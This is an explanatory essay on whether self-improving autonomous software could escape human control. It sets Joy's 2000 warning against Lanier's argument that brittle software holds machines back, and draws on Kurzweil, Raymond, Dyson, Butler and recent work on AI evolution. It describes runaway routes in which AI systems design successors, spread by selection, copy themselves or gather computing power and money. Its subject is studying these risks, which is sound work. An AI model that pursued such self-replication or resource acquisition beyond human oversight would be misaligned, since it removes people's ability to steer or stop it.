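# Could self-improving autonomous software run out of control? The arguments and the evidence

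## The dispute and the terms it uses

Autonomous software chooses and carries out a series of actions without a person approving each one. Examples include a program that trades shares by itself and an AI agent that repairs a website while its owner sleeps. Since the middle of the twentieth century, computer scientists have argued about whether such software could start a runaway process, meaning one that sustains or speeds up its own growth until people can no longer stop or steer it. The usual worry is that machines will copy themselves, or design better machines, faster than any human institution can respond.

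Two essays from 2000 still frame much of the argument. Bill Joy, chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, warned that machines able to copy and improve themselves might end human control of the future, and perhaps human life. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, replied within months in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). He argued that real software is too fault-prone to do what Joy feared, and that treating machines as autonomous is itself dangerous.

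### Joy's warning

Joy's article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", appeared in the April 2000 issue of Wired magazine. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, a reply to Joy, noted that Wired had spent most of a decade enthusiastically promoting digital technology, so a warning in its pages was a change of tone. Joy had standing as an engineer, having led the design of the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped to lead the development of the Java programming language.

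He discussed forecasts by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* had come out the year before, and by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec. Their forecasts relied on Moore's law, the observation that computing speed for a given cost roughly doubles every year and a half. At that pace, speed doubles twenty times in thirty years, which multiplies it by about a million. On some estimates, computers would match the human brain in raw power by about 2020, and the forecasters expected autonomous machines to follow.

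In *Killjoy*, a Salon interview from spring 2000, Joy listed seven ways in which robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (the building of machines at the scale of molecules) differ from nuclear weapons. Three bear directly on runaway processes. First, progress was so fast that people thought things impossible shortly before they happened. Second, self-replication lets one person have an enormous effect. Joy's example was the attacks of February 2000, which flooded large websites with traffic and were probably the work of one person using replicated code. Third, a release may be irreversible, because nobody can call back a deadly thing that copies itself, whereas a war that destroys cities still leaves life on Earth. The other four points concerned control and prediction: the technologies were commercial, a designer would need only a personal computer, machines that reproduce blur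 the line between machines and living things, and nobody could foresee the results in any detail.

The Register (2000) reported that Joy's main concern was destructive self-replication, along with robots going out of human control. Brown and Duguid likewise thought he worried less about malicious people than about things getting "out of hand altogether". Yet in the Salon interview he repeatedly brought up "crazy people" who would design diseases on their own computers. Misuse and loss of control are different dangers and need different remedies. A malicious person matters to the question of runaway software only if what they release keeps going without further help.

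Joy wanted society to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that the developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Moravec went further at a Stanford University forum, arguing that the machines would be a higher form of evolution and that people should be proud to create them, even if the machines wiped humanity out. Joy answered that human change had long been cultural rather than genetic, and that people who had designed constitutions and social safety nets could also choose not to build their own replacements.

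### Lanier's answer

"One Half a Manifesto" first appeared on Edge, a website where scientists and writers publish and discuss essays. Edge's *archive 2000* (2000) lists it under 11 November, but it was online by 29 September, when Eugene Leitl pasted the text into a mailing-list message titled *Lanier's losing his edge?* (2000). Wired reprinted the essay in December with the subtitle "Why stupid software will save the future from neo-Darwinian machines", as recorded in Emergent Epistemology Salon's *Cybernetic Totalism* (2008).

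Lanier attacked six beliefs that he collectively called cybernetic totalism. The first five are philosophical or general, and include the claims that people are nothing more than patterns of information and that something like Darwin's theory explains all creativity. The sixth is a prediction that computers are improving so quickly that they will soon overwhelm people and everything else. Harvey Blume, reviewing the essay for The American Prospect, thought the attack on all-embracing theories was the best thing in it and regretted that respondents preferred to argue over practical matters. But Lanier wrote that readers could judge his case against the prediction separately from his views on the other five beliefs. A person can think that minds are computations and still doubt that software will run out of control.

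Lanier argued against the prediction by pointing to the poor quality of real programs, which he expected to persist however fast the hardware became. He told people who looked forward to autonomous machines that "there is no difference between machine autonomy and the abdication of human responsibility." In his view, particular people would be responsible for whatever happened. He was also terrified that the gulf between the very rich and everyone else would grow so wide that they might become different species.

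Those who replied on Edge included the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the historian of technology George Dyson and the Wired editor Kevin Kelly. In a longer reply there, *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil declined the label "cybernetic totalist".

### Four more terms

*Brittleness* is the tendency of software to fail outright rather than gradually after a small change in its code or surroundings. For example, a program with one character missing may not start at all. In Lanier's words, software "breaks before it bends". Joy's experience matched his on this point. Joy, who was then working on reliability, told Salon, "Every time I touch anything I break it".

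*Natural selection* is the change in a population that follows when its members vary, pass on their traits and spread at different rates. The definition doesn't require genes or living things, so it can apply to programs. It also doesn't imply progress, because the variants that spread become common whether or not they are good at tasks people care about.

*Recursive self-improvement* means an AI system helping to build a more capable system, which then does the same, and so on. Some writers define it more strictly. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, an explainer for the news site Axios, reserved the term for a model that builds better versions of itself without human guidance. Whether recursive self-improvement has arrived can therefore depend on the definition. A laboratory where AI does much of the work under human direction has begun it only in the broad sense. That sense is more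 useful here because it leaves open how much the people involved still control.

*Human-centred design* means designing software as a tool that people understand, direct and can stop, and whose use they remain responsible for. Lanier's favourite example of the opposite was a word processor that retypes what its user has just typed. In a talk on Edge, *The Central Metaphor of Everything?*, he blamed such features on the belief that computers resemble people, which tempts designers to automate too much too early. A human-centred program can still be highly automated, as long as a person can see what it is doing, overrule it and answer for the result.

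### Three routes to a runaway process

Joy's warning ran together several things that work differently, and much of the later argument has done the same.

One route is deliberate design, in which an AI system designs a better one that then takes over the designing. Lanier described this as computers designing their own successors in "ever swifter passages". Each round has to produce a real gain in the ability to design the next system. If the gains shrink, the process slows down and need not run away.

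Selection is another route, and it needs no designer. Suppose two variants of a program start out in equal numbers, and each hour one multiplies by 2 and the other by 2.2. After two days the faster variant makes up about 99% of the population, though its only advantage is that it spreads faster. Selection can keep producing novelty only if copying also introduces new variants and some of them work. Whether they work depends on how brittle the program is.

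The last route is copying, or some other feedback loop, without any improvement in the software. If each copy of a program leaves $R$ further copies on average before someone removes it, one copy becomes $R^t$ copies after $t$ rounds. The number grows exponentially when $R$ is above 1, and the program dies out when $R$ is below 1. A program that doubles every hour passes 16 million copies within a day, even if no copy is more capable than the first. Brown and Duguid compared the fear of runaway replication to nuclear scientists' fear of an unstoppable chain reaction, and cited the "I love you" computer virus, which spread from a student's computer in Manila to machines around the world. Feedback loops can also occur without copying. For example, two trading programs that each respond to the other's sales can drive a price down while both follow their instructions exactly.

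A scenario can combine these routes. Scribner described a current version of the worry in which self-improving systems also copy themselves, so that selection favours those best at acquiring computing power and money. It is still useful to identify which route a scenario depends on, because an obstacle to one may not affect another.

### Two proposed brakes

"We are being propelled into this new century," Joy wrote, "with no plan, no control, no brakes." Lanier's essay contains two possible brakes. The first is the brittleness of software, which would be an accidental brake, since nobody designed it for safety and most programmers would be glad to see it gone. The second is human-centred design, which people have to choose and keep choosing.

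| Route | What grows | Brittle software | Human-centred design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate design | The ability of each new system | Meant to stop it: faulty software cannot produce a better successor | Meant to stop it: people decide whether to build and run each successor |
| Selection | The share of the variants that spread best | Meant to stop it: most changes break a program, so few variants survive to compete | Meant to stop it: people decide which variants to copy |
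| Copying or feedback | The number of copies, or the size of the effect | Not meant to stop it: an exact copy needs no change to the code | Meant to stop it: people can see the process and switch it off |

The gap in the third row is serious. Joy pointed to the reason in his interview, though he was talking about attackers. He said destructive uses do not need reliable software, because a burglar can try houses until he finds one with a broken alarm, while the householder needs an alarm that works. So although bad software may prevent a machine from designing its successor, it also leaves faults through which a hostile program can enter and multiply.

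In principle, human-centred design covers all three rows, but only for software whose makers adopt it. It does not constrain someone who deliberately releases a self-copying program. It also depends on the people in charge paying attention and having the time and authority to act.

Brown and Duguid argued that anything that replicates depends on a material environment that limits it, and that courts, markets, governments and protest movements constantly redirect technologies. Their example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s but soon met boycotts and regulation. Such forces could help slow any of the three routes if society has time to react, but Joy argued that the process might move too fast for that.

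### Why the dispute matters now

When Lanier wrote, he could say that people had shown no sign of being able to write software that would start machines designing their successors. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Scribner reported that Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, estimated that AI leads about 26% of its research and development. Critics told of in the same report see this as a milestone in the automation of coding, not a sign of impending doom. They may be right about the doom, but a machine that helps build its successor is no longer only a thought experiment, and people can now test both brakes.

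### What argument, experiment and field records can settle

Argument can establish what a runaway process would need. For example, Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in a reply to Joy, excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, that faster chips do not by themselves make machines smarter, let alone able to replicate. Anyone who forecasts from Moore's law therefore also needs a premise about software. But argument cannot supply the quantities, such as how much a given improvement in an AI system speeds up work on the next one. Forecasters who guessed at quantities like these have erred in both directions. Brown and Duguid recalled that experts in 1974 expected some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was around 100. In the same essay, they listed natural language processing among the things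 that always seem about to arrive, and computers now converse fluently with more than a billion people.

Experiments can supply some of the missing numbers. Researchers can measure a program's brittleness by making thousands of random changes to it and counting how many leave it working. They can also let an AI system rewrite its own code and compare its scores before and after. The results apply only to the programs, tests and run lengths used. A score can rise because the system has found a weakness in the test, and a week-long experiment cannot show whether the gains would continue for years.

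Field records are the histories of computer worms, trading failures and incidents with AI agents. They show how quickly real organisations notice that they have lost control of a process and whether they can shut it down, which is hard to reproduce in a laboratory. But they cover only what somebody detected and was willing to disclose, and they are weak evidence about anything new. Decades without a machine that improved itself out of human control prove little if no machine in that time could improve itself at all. Joy's worst case was a release that nobody could reverse, and a record of the first such release would come too late to be useful.

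## The argument that brittle software holds machines back

Lanier never laid out his case against runaway machines as a formal argument. The pieces lie in *One Half a Manifesto* and several later essays, among complaints about Unix and Microsoft Word. Together they make five steps:

1. For computers to design ever better successors, somebody must first supply a program good enough to start the process, and it would have to be far better than any existing software.
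2. People have shown no sign of being able to write that program.
3. Faster hardware does not supply it, because the difficulties of software grow along with the hardware.
4. Waiting for the program to evolve would take far too long.
5. Machines will therefore go on depending on people to write, repair and run their software.

Lanier allowed that microscopic robots might soon do new things, and concluded only that they would still need people. If hardware kept improving for another twenty or thirty years while software stayed mediocre, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where almost everyone would be busy keeping the computers running.

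He was also arguing from the record, not proving that anything was impossible. Over half a century, hardware had improved enormously and software only somewhat, and he expected that to continue unless there were "unforeseen intellectual achievements". He wrote that if the forecasts of Kurzweil and others had any credibility, the most important question about the future of mankind was whether software is unwieldy because people write it badly or because of something in software itself. If people are the problem, a better programmer, which might be a machine, could solve it.

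### Why programs break

In *Why Gordian Software Has Convinced Me to Believe in the Reality* (2003), Lanier offered a theory of why software is brittle. He argued that the founders of computer science thought of information as signals travelling down a wire. A wire delivers one value at a time, so the sender and receiver must agree beforehand on a protocol that defines what each position in the sequence means. The parts of a program also exchange messages under protocols, and if one part departs even slightly from the agreed format, the other may misread everything that follows. In an extreme case, Lanier wrote in *Jaron's World*, a column for Discover magazine, flipping a single bit might crash a program.

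Error correction has limits. The Internet's transmission protocol resends data that arrive damaged, but this works because engineers can assume that the checking code is correct. Lanier wrote that some of the code in a large program is always faulty, so the checking code must itself be checked, and so on without end.

These problems get worse as programs grow. Suppose a program works only if every one of its modules works, and each module has a 99.9% chance of working, independently of the others. With 10 modules the program works 99% of the time. With 1,000 it works 37% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never works. Engineers avoid such high failure rates by testing modules and isolating faults, both of which take labour. Lanier thought programmers underrated the problem because they learn their trade on small programs, which work well. Sketchpad, the program that founded computer graphics,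 was small enough for Ivan Sutherland to write by himself as a student in the 1960s.

According to Sky Lemon's *Interview with Jaron Lanier on "Phenotropic" Development* (2003), a post on the technology site Slashdot, Lanier predicted that without a new way of making software, nobody would write programs longer than about 10 million lines, however fast processors became. Taken literally, the prediction was wrong. The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, passed 10 million lines in 2008 and 40 million in 2025, and its programmers used mostly traditional methods. Lanier could fairly reply that much of the kernel consists of drivers for particular devices, few of which any one computer uses. But dividing a program into parts that seldom interact is an ordinary way to control brittleness.

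Kurzweil's *One Half of an Argument* (2001) rejected the idea that complex software must be fragile. Software already controlled a growing share of aircraft landings and monitored patients in critical care, with very few breakdowns, and Kurzweil knew of no crash caused by automated landing software. He thought Lanier suffered from "engineer's pessimism", the habit of judging a whole field by the difficulties in one's own work.

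These are good examples, but they answer only part of Lanier's claim that it was "essentially impossible" to get computers to perform complex tasks in a "reliable but modifiable way". The makers of landing software make it reliable by testing it heavily and changing it little. A program that improves itself has to stay reliable while changing a great deal.

A worse example came later in aviation, when two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after a flight-control program, reacting to false sensor readings, repeatedly pushed their noses down. In a 2023 interview with Florence Read for the website UnHerd, Lanier blamed the way Boeing had sold and documented the program and trained pilots to use it, not the program's basic function. The program kept running on bad information rather than stopping, which is a different kind of fragility from the one he had described in 2000.

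### Lock-in

Lock-in means that a piece of software becomes harder to change as other software comes to depend on it. Lanier's best example is the computer file, which he discusses in *The Gory Antigora*, a 2006 essay that opened an online debate at Cato Unbound. Until the mid-1980s, some influential computer scientists opposed files because they expected them to be incompatible with one another. Ted Nelson, who invented linked digital content, and Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, both wanted one giant field of data without boundaries. But Unix, Windows and the Macintosh all adopted files, and other software came to rely on them. Lanier thought physicists were more likely to give up the photon within a century than computer scientists were to give up the file within a millennium.

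Programmers also make software harder to modify by taking shortcuts. Making a program easy for the next programmer to change takes time and money, so each one leaves the next with more to untangle. Lanier remarked in 2000 that this might happen even if the programmers were not human. An AI system working to a deadline has the same reason to take shortcuts.

Eric Raymond, a programmer and advocate of open-source software, thought lock-in was a myth. In Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier*, he cited the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis and added his own argument that a monopolist that has already sold to everybody can raise its revenue only by raising its prices, until customers find it cheaper to leave. He thought this was why the Internet's open protocols had beaten the big computer companies' private networks. Kurzweil also pointed to the Internet, asking why every aspect of it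 keeps expanding if a complex support system causes lock-in.

Raymond was writing about customers leaving a seller, and Kurzweil about adding to a system. Lanier claimed that it is hard to replace a part that other parts depend on, and the Internet is evidence for this. Engineers standardised a new addressing scheme in the 1990s because the old one would run out of addresses, and a quarter of a century later networks were still running both.

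Still, needing a lot of work doesn't make a change impossible, and Lanier was measuring that work in human labour. If machines can rewrite old code easily, lock-in weakens. A self-improving system might also leave the old layers alone and make its improvements elsewhere.

### Why faster processors are not enough

Around 1990 Lanier had a laptop with a program that indexed all his files in about an hour. By 2000 he had a far faster laptop, but the indexing took all night. He gave two general reasons for such slowdowns.

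One is that the work can grow faster than the data. Let $f(n)$ be the number of steps a task takes on $n$ items. If both the data and the speed of the processor grow 1,000-fold, from a million items to a billion, the running time changes by the factor

$$\frac{f(10^9)}{1000 \times f(10^6)}.$$

| Steps needed for $n$ items | Change in running time | A one-second task now takes |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ | None | 1 second |
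| $n \log n$ | 1.5 times as long | 1.5 seconds |
| $n^2$ | 1,000 times as long | About 17 minutes |
| $n^3$ | 1,000,000 times as long | About 12 days |

The factor is 1.5 because the logarithm of a billion is one and a half times that of a million. Tasks that compare every item with every other item fall in the $n^2$ row. For a task that takes $2^n$ steps, a processor 1,000 times faster handles only about ten more items in the same time.

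Lanier was right that few essential algorithms scale in exact proportion to the data, but the table shows how much the scaling varies between tasks. Sorting, which millions of programs do constantly, needs only about $n \log n$ steps, so faster hardware offsets almost all of the growth. The argument has force for tasks in the lower rows, but in 2000 nobody knew which row designing a better computer program belonged to.

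His other reason was that the parts of a system improve at different rates. On his laptops, disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connection to the disk. If a new disk holds 1,000 times as much as the old one and the connection is 100 times as fast, reading the whole disk takes ten times as long. A job that took an hour now takes ten hours, and a faster processor does not help because the connection limits the speed.

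Kurzweil offered a less gloomy explanation: computers stay sluggish because people keep giving them more to do. He argued that if users froze the functions of their software, faster hardware would soon remove the delays. He suggested that anyone who missed the old programs try working with one. In 1985 a speech-recognition package cost $5,000, had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and needed three hours of training. By 2001 one that cost $50 had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, recognized continuous speech and needed five minutes of training. He estimated that the productivity of software development doubled about every six years, while the computing power a dollar would buy doubled about every year.

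Over thirty years, those two rates would make programmers 32 times as productive and processors about a billion times as cost-effective. By Kurzweil's own figures, then, software falls further behind hardware every year, which is close to Lanier's complaint. Kurzweil thought the slower rate was fast enough. He also pointed to the human brain, whose connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits. It still thinks in real time because so many connections work at once. The brain therefore counts against any argument from scaling alone, because it is a physical system that overcomes the penalties in the table well enough to be intelligent.

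The two men also disagreed about extrapolating trends in general. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), Lanier compared the forecasters to a dinosaur that notices its species growing and predicts descendants able to touch the Moon. Kurzweil replied that extra size may or may not help an animal, whereas cheaper computing is always an advantage. He added that whenever one computing technology had reached its limits, another had taken over, and he counted five such technologies so far, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. But all five are hardware, and Lanier did not dispute the forecast for hardware.

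### Fast layers and slow layers

Lanier considered a way round lock-in. Someone might run a neural network on an old operating system such as Linux and wait for better hardware to make it so large and fast that it had an insight and rewrote the operating system. He answered that in every known example "a layer that can change fast also can't change very much". Germs quickly become resistant to a new drug, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. In 2000 a programmer could quickly write a Java applet, a small program that runs inside a web page, but it would look much like any other applet. Slow layers, such as operating systems, protect the fast ones but also limit how far they can change.

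He offered this as a pattern that might reflect an inherent trade-off, and it was a fair description of software at the time. Large neural networks have since broken the pattern. Their designers write a fairly short program that adjusts billions of numbers over weeks or months of training. Nearly the same program can learn to translate languages or write code, depending on the data. The numbers form a layer that changes fast, and they can change enormously while the layers beneath them, including the operating system, hardly change.

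Lanier's argument also assumes that people could not write the program to start the process. He thought those who hoped computers would become smart on their own were dodging the problem. People made the AI systems that now help build their successors by writing programs that adjust other programs to fit data, rather than by writing the systems line by line.

### Small changes and small effects

Lanier's essay for Cato Unbound contains the most precise version of the brittleness argument. For anything to adapt by small steps, small changes must usually have small effects. Lanier wrote that most small changes to DNA do little or nothing, so natural selection can compare slightly different creatures and keep the better ones. Small changes to a program too often cause crashes, which "teach observers nothing". John Perry Barlow, an early campaigner for freedom on the Internet, accepted the point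 in Cato Unbound's *Reply to Lanier* (2006) and wrote of the "antievolutionary nature" of current software.

In Cato Unbound, Raymond called the biology a howler. He wrote that anyone who had seen the effect of a single mutation in a fruit fly's homeobox genes, which control the layout of its body, would have no illusions that biology is smooth. People see few genetic failures because most of the victims die in the womb.

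The fruit fly doesn't refute Lanier, who had said only that disastrous mutations are infrequent. He wrote in *Jaron's World* that small changes in DNA have small effects "not always, but often enough" for gradual evolution. The point about the womb is a much stronger objection. Lanier had argued that all people have different genes and few have serious birth defects, but living people are a filtered sample. Their genetic differences have already proved survivable, many of them over thousands of generations, so they are weak evidence of what a new random change would do. A fair comparison would make random changes to both genes and programs and count the failures. Biologists and computer scientists have done such counts, which show that ordinary programs are less fragile than either man supposed.

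Even if Lanier was right about code, its lack of smoothness mainly obstructs random changes. Human programmers manage to change brittle code every day because they choose their edits. They also learn from failures, since an error message often gives the line where a program failed and a failed test shows which function is wrong. The argument is therefore strong for software that evolves by random mutation but much weaker for an AI system that can read code.

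Lanier sketched, as a farce, a future in which robots design robots and the owners of the great computer networks become almost a new species. He argued that brittle software would greatly slow any such takeoff, but that the scenario would become "possible, or even normative" if somebody found a way to get rid of brittleness. He warned readers to distrust computer scientists who said they already knew how, because work on the problem produces many promising partial results that turn out to be useless. In Cato Unbound's *Kicking Off the Conversation* (2006), he guessed that fixing digital systems might take centuries.

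### Impossible, or dangerous?

Daniel Dennett, one of the philosophers Lanier had attacked, asked whether Lanier thought the dream of superior machines was impossible for some deep reason, or thought its promoters were dangerous because they might succeed. McCarty's *cybernetic totalism, creative error and Sirens' voices* (2000), a post to a mailing list for humanities scholars, reproduces part of Dennett's comment, which appeared on Edge. Dennett had noticed the same tension in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a 1976 book by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. He suggested that the best reading of Lanier was a position in between, in which the promoters are wrong but people who take them seriously will end up building something else that is evil.

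Much in the manifesto fits this reading. Lanier's main practical objection to the belief in intelligent machines was that it leads people to build and tolerate bad software now, whatever happens later. But he also called the maddening faults of computers "the best insurance our species has" for long-term survival. Insurance is only useful against something that could happen, so his remark implies that the machines would be dangerous if their software were good.

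Lanier was himself trying to make software better. In a 2003 essay, he proposed building large programs from modules that recognise one another as patterns, much as a robot finds its way around a messy room, instead of relying on an exact protocol. Pattern recognition is designed to tolerate frequent small errors. He called the approach "phenotropic", meaning roughly that surfaces interact. His first trials included software that followed a person's face through a camera, predicted how it would move next and used its mistakes to adjust itself. He wrote that, with luck, the result might be "a tool that improves itself automatically".

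He wanted this for sound reasons, such as better simulations for surgeons. But if he had succeeded on a large scale, he would have removed the protection that brittle software was supposed to provide. He had never proposed keeping software bad for safety's sake, and he hoped instead that people would take responsibility for their tools. Dennett's question still shows that the brittleness argument gives little comfort by itself, because programmers all over the world are paid to make software less brittle.

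### Three kinds of brittleness

Lanier used one word for at least three weaknesses, and they need not occur together.

*Brittleness under edits* means that a small change to a program's code makes it fail. This would obstruct evolution by random mutation, and it means that any program that modifies itself risks breaking itself.

*Brittleness under unfamiliar inputs* means that an unchanged program fails when it receives input its makers did not prepare for. The false sensor readings on the 737 Max were inputs of this kind. A program with this weakness may be easy to modify but unsafe to run unsupervised.

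*Dependence on a maintained environment* means that a program runs only while other things stay as it needs them, including the operating system, the hardware, the power supply and the people who look after all three. Lanier argued in Cato Unbound that a program is only a string of marks without a computer to decode it, and that the two must match perfectly. He therefore called every program "mortal", and gave NASA as an example of an organisation that cannot read much of its old data.

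The first of these supports the claim that software improves slowly, and the last supports the claim that machines will continue to need people. An argument that switches between these two claims can seem to have more evidence than it does.

### What trained neural networks change

Kurzweil suggested in 2001 that self-organising methods could let engineers make systems more complex without making them more brittle. His examples were neural networks, Markov models (which learn the probabilities of moving from one state to another) and genetic algorithms (which evolve solutions by mutation and selection). Lanier's own remedy was very similar. Both men expected less brittle software to come from statistical pattern recognition, though Kurzweil expected its design to come largely from copying the brain, which today's neural networks resemble only loosely.

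A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations whose adjustable numbers are called weights. During training, a program measures the network's error $E$ on a set of examples and works out, for every weight, whether raising it slightly would raise or lower the error. It then moves all the weights a little in the helpful direction:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla E(w_{\text{old}}).$$

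Here $\nabla E$ is the list of slopes, one for each weight, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. The method works because, for a small change $\delta$ in the weights,

$$E(w + \delta) \approx E(w) + \nabla E(w) \cdot \delta.$$

A small change to the weights has a small effect that the slopes predict. This is the smoothness that Lanier said code lacked. If a weight of 2.00 multiplies an input of 3, moving the weight to 2.01 changes the result from 6.00 to 6.03. By contrast, changing one character in a bank's program, from "greater than" to "less than", could make it approve exactly the loans it should refuse. Training changes a network in thousands of small steps, each of which must preserve most of what the network can already do. This could not work if small edits broke networks the way Lanier said they break code.

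Neural networks are still brittle in some ways. In the standard 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of a weight changes it by about one part in ten million, but flipping the first bit of its exponent can multiply it by more than $10^{38}$ and ruin the network's output. The programs that train and run the network are also ordinary code, and a wrong character in either can stop it from working. So an AI system that works on its successor's training program still faces this brittleness, though it can test each change before keeping it.

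Unfamiliar inputs remain a problem. Networks tolerate misspelled words and blurred photographs that would have defeated most programs in 2000, but since 2013 researchers have known that changes too slight for a person to notice can make a network misread an image. Part of the reason is that many tiny changes can add up to a large one. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose one unit in a network multiplies each number by a weight of about 0.01, positive or negative, and adds up the results. If each number then shifts by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the total, each shift adds only 0.0001, but together they add about 15, which may be enough to change the network's answer. Training improves a network through a similar effect, by making a huge number of tiny changes that all push the same way. A network that tolerates small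 edits to itself can therefore still fail on a badly chosen input.

When such a network fails, it usually keeps running and returns an answer that may look as reliable as any other, whereas a traditional program that receives malformed data often halts with an error message. In Lanier's phrase, the network bends before it breaks. That makes it more useful, but it also removes part of the accidental restraint that brittleness provides, because a crash at least ends whatever the program was doing.

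Networks also depend on their environment, since a file of weights without the right software and chips is as meaningless as Lanier's orphaned program. Lanier exaggerated how completely environments vanish when he called the odds against a lost one reappearing astronomical. Hobbyists run 1980s video games on modern computers with emulators, programs that imitate the old machines. More importantly, in 2006 he pictured large numbers of people constantly tweaking the world's computers to keep software running, and AI systems can now do some of that work. These systems still need factories to make their chips and power stations to run them, and as long as people control those, the last of the five steps holds for systems of that size.

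Brittleness gives much less protection against a small program that copies itself. Such a program doesn't need its own special environment, because lock-in has put the same operating systems on hundreds of millions of machines, which their owners pay to maintain.

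## Competing Darwinian accounts of machine evolution

The English writer Samuel Butler applied natural selection to machinery in 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In 2000 the same idea provided a possible answer to Lanier's objection that nobody could write the program to start a runaway process, because the program might evolve instead.

### Lewontin's three conditions

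In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich quote the biologist Richard Lewontin, who in 1970 reduced natural selection to three conditions. Selection occurs when individuals in a population differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks replaced the condition about parents and offspring with a looser one, retention, which requires each new version to resemble the one before it but does not require anything to copy itself. Web browsers meet this condition because programmers build each release from the last, and makers of rival browsers imitate features that users like.

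Before applying the conditions to AI, one has to decide what counts as an individual.

| Individual | Variation | Inheritance | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program | Differences in code and settings | Almost perfect | A person installs it, or it installs itself |
| A trained model | Differences in weights, data and training method | Weights, data or design carried into a successor | A developer trains or adapts a new model from it |
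| A running instance of a model | Differences in instructions, memory and task | Weights shared with every other instance | An operator pays for more computing power |
| A company's product line | Differences in features, price and manner | Designs, customers and know-how | The company sells more and releases another version |

An ordinary program is a poor candidate for Darwinian evolution because evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect, and computers copy too well. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation, which makes them a marginal case.

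Trained models fit a Darwinian account better. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) treats whole models as the individuals in an evolving population. Developers copy, modify or abandon them, or distil them into successors by training a new model on an old one's outputs. But *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) objects that heritable variation does not arise naturally in modern AI. A single model produces no variants of itself, and training many models towards the same goal makes them more alike. Most of the variation comes from people choosing different data and objectives. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) accordingly describes the reproduction of models as "semi-directed".

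Inheritance also works differently, because a copy of a model starts with everything the original learned in training. A blacksmith's children are not born with the muscles their parent built at work. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after a predecessor of Darwin's who believed that animals evolved this way. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) counts learned improvements that pass to later models as Lamarckian evolution, and selection among existing models as Darwinian. Evolution can be much faster with Lamarckian inheritance, because useful changes do not have to arise by chance.

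Whether the AI population is growing can also depend on what counts as an individual. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) counts running instances, so its population size measures computing power. Instances earn revenue and attention, which can pay for more instances. If a company runs the same model on ten times as many chips, its population grows tenfold by this count, but its variety does not increase.

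### Butler's machines and their human bees

Butler was farming sheep in New Zealand when he published "Darwin Among the Machines" in a Christchurch newspaper. He observed that the pocket watch had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, though his tone leaves it unclear how serious he was.

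In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler answered the obvious objection that machines do not reproduce. A scholar in the novel's imaginary country points out that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody says that clover has no reproductive system. He argues that people help machines reproduce in the same way. People also compete on the machines' behalf. Since machines cannot fight one another, they have "got man to do their struggling for them", and a manufacturer who fails to replace bad machines with better ones loses out to others who do. The scholar persuades the country's inhabitants, who destroy every machine that has been in use for less than 271 years.

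This fully explains how selection could act on machines that don't copy themselves, but it doesn't show that the machines it favors will be bad for people. Bees benefit from the clover they pollinate, and a mill owner bought a better steam engine because it served the mill. Butler's scholar has to add that people will grow more dependent on machines until stopping would do them too much harm, which is an economic claim rather than a Darwinian one.

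Another scholar in *Erewhon* replies that machines are extra limbs, so a man with a spade merely has a longer forearm. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a similar modern theory. It reports on researchers who ask whether people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, as once-separate cells did when they formed the first complex cells. The researchers see early signs of this in people's growing dependence on AI. If they are right, asking whether machines will displace people is a little like asking whether mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, displaced the cell, though it would still matter whether people or AI made the decisions.

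### Dyson's defence of lousy code

The historian George Dyson took Butler's title for a book in 1997. According to the Los Angeles Times review *Evolutionary Idea*, he argued that the world's networked computers together make up a form of intelligent life, evolving in ways people may never understand. When Lanier argued that bad software would hold machines back, Dyson answered, in a reply that McCarty reproduces, that "it is lousy code that is bringing the digital universe to life". He thought that perfect code would leave the world's computers carrying out fixed instructions for ever, and that crashes and ambiguities were pushing software towards methods that tolerate faults. One such method was to match by shape, as molecules do, instead of looking up an exact address. Three years later, Lanier proposed something very similar to make software less brittle.

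Dyson drew on a 1956 paper by John von Neumann, a founder of computing, on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The simplest such method is a vote. If three parts do the same calculation, and each is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

With $p = 0.01$ this is about 0.0003, so the vote cuts the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 3,400. Dyson asserted that unreliable code on good hardware gives the "same results" as good code on unreliable hardware. But the formula holds only if failures are independent. Three chips seldom fail on the same calculation by chance, but three copies of a faulty program fail on exactly the same inputs, so voting can't correct the errors. Engineers can have separate teams write the three programs, but this is expensive, and even then people tend to make the same mistakes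 in the same difficult places.

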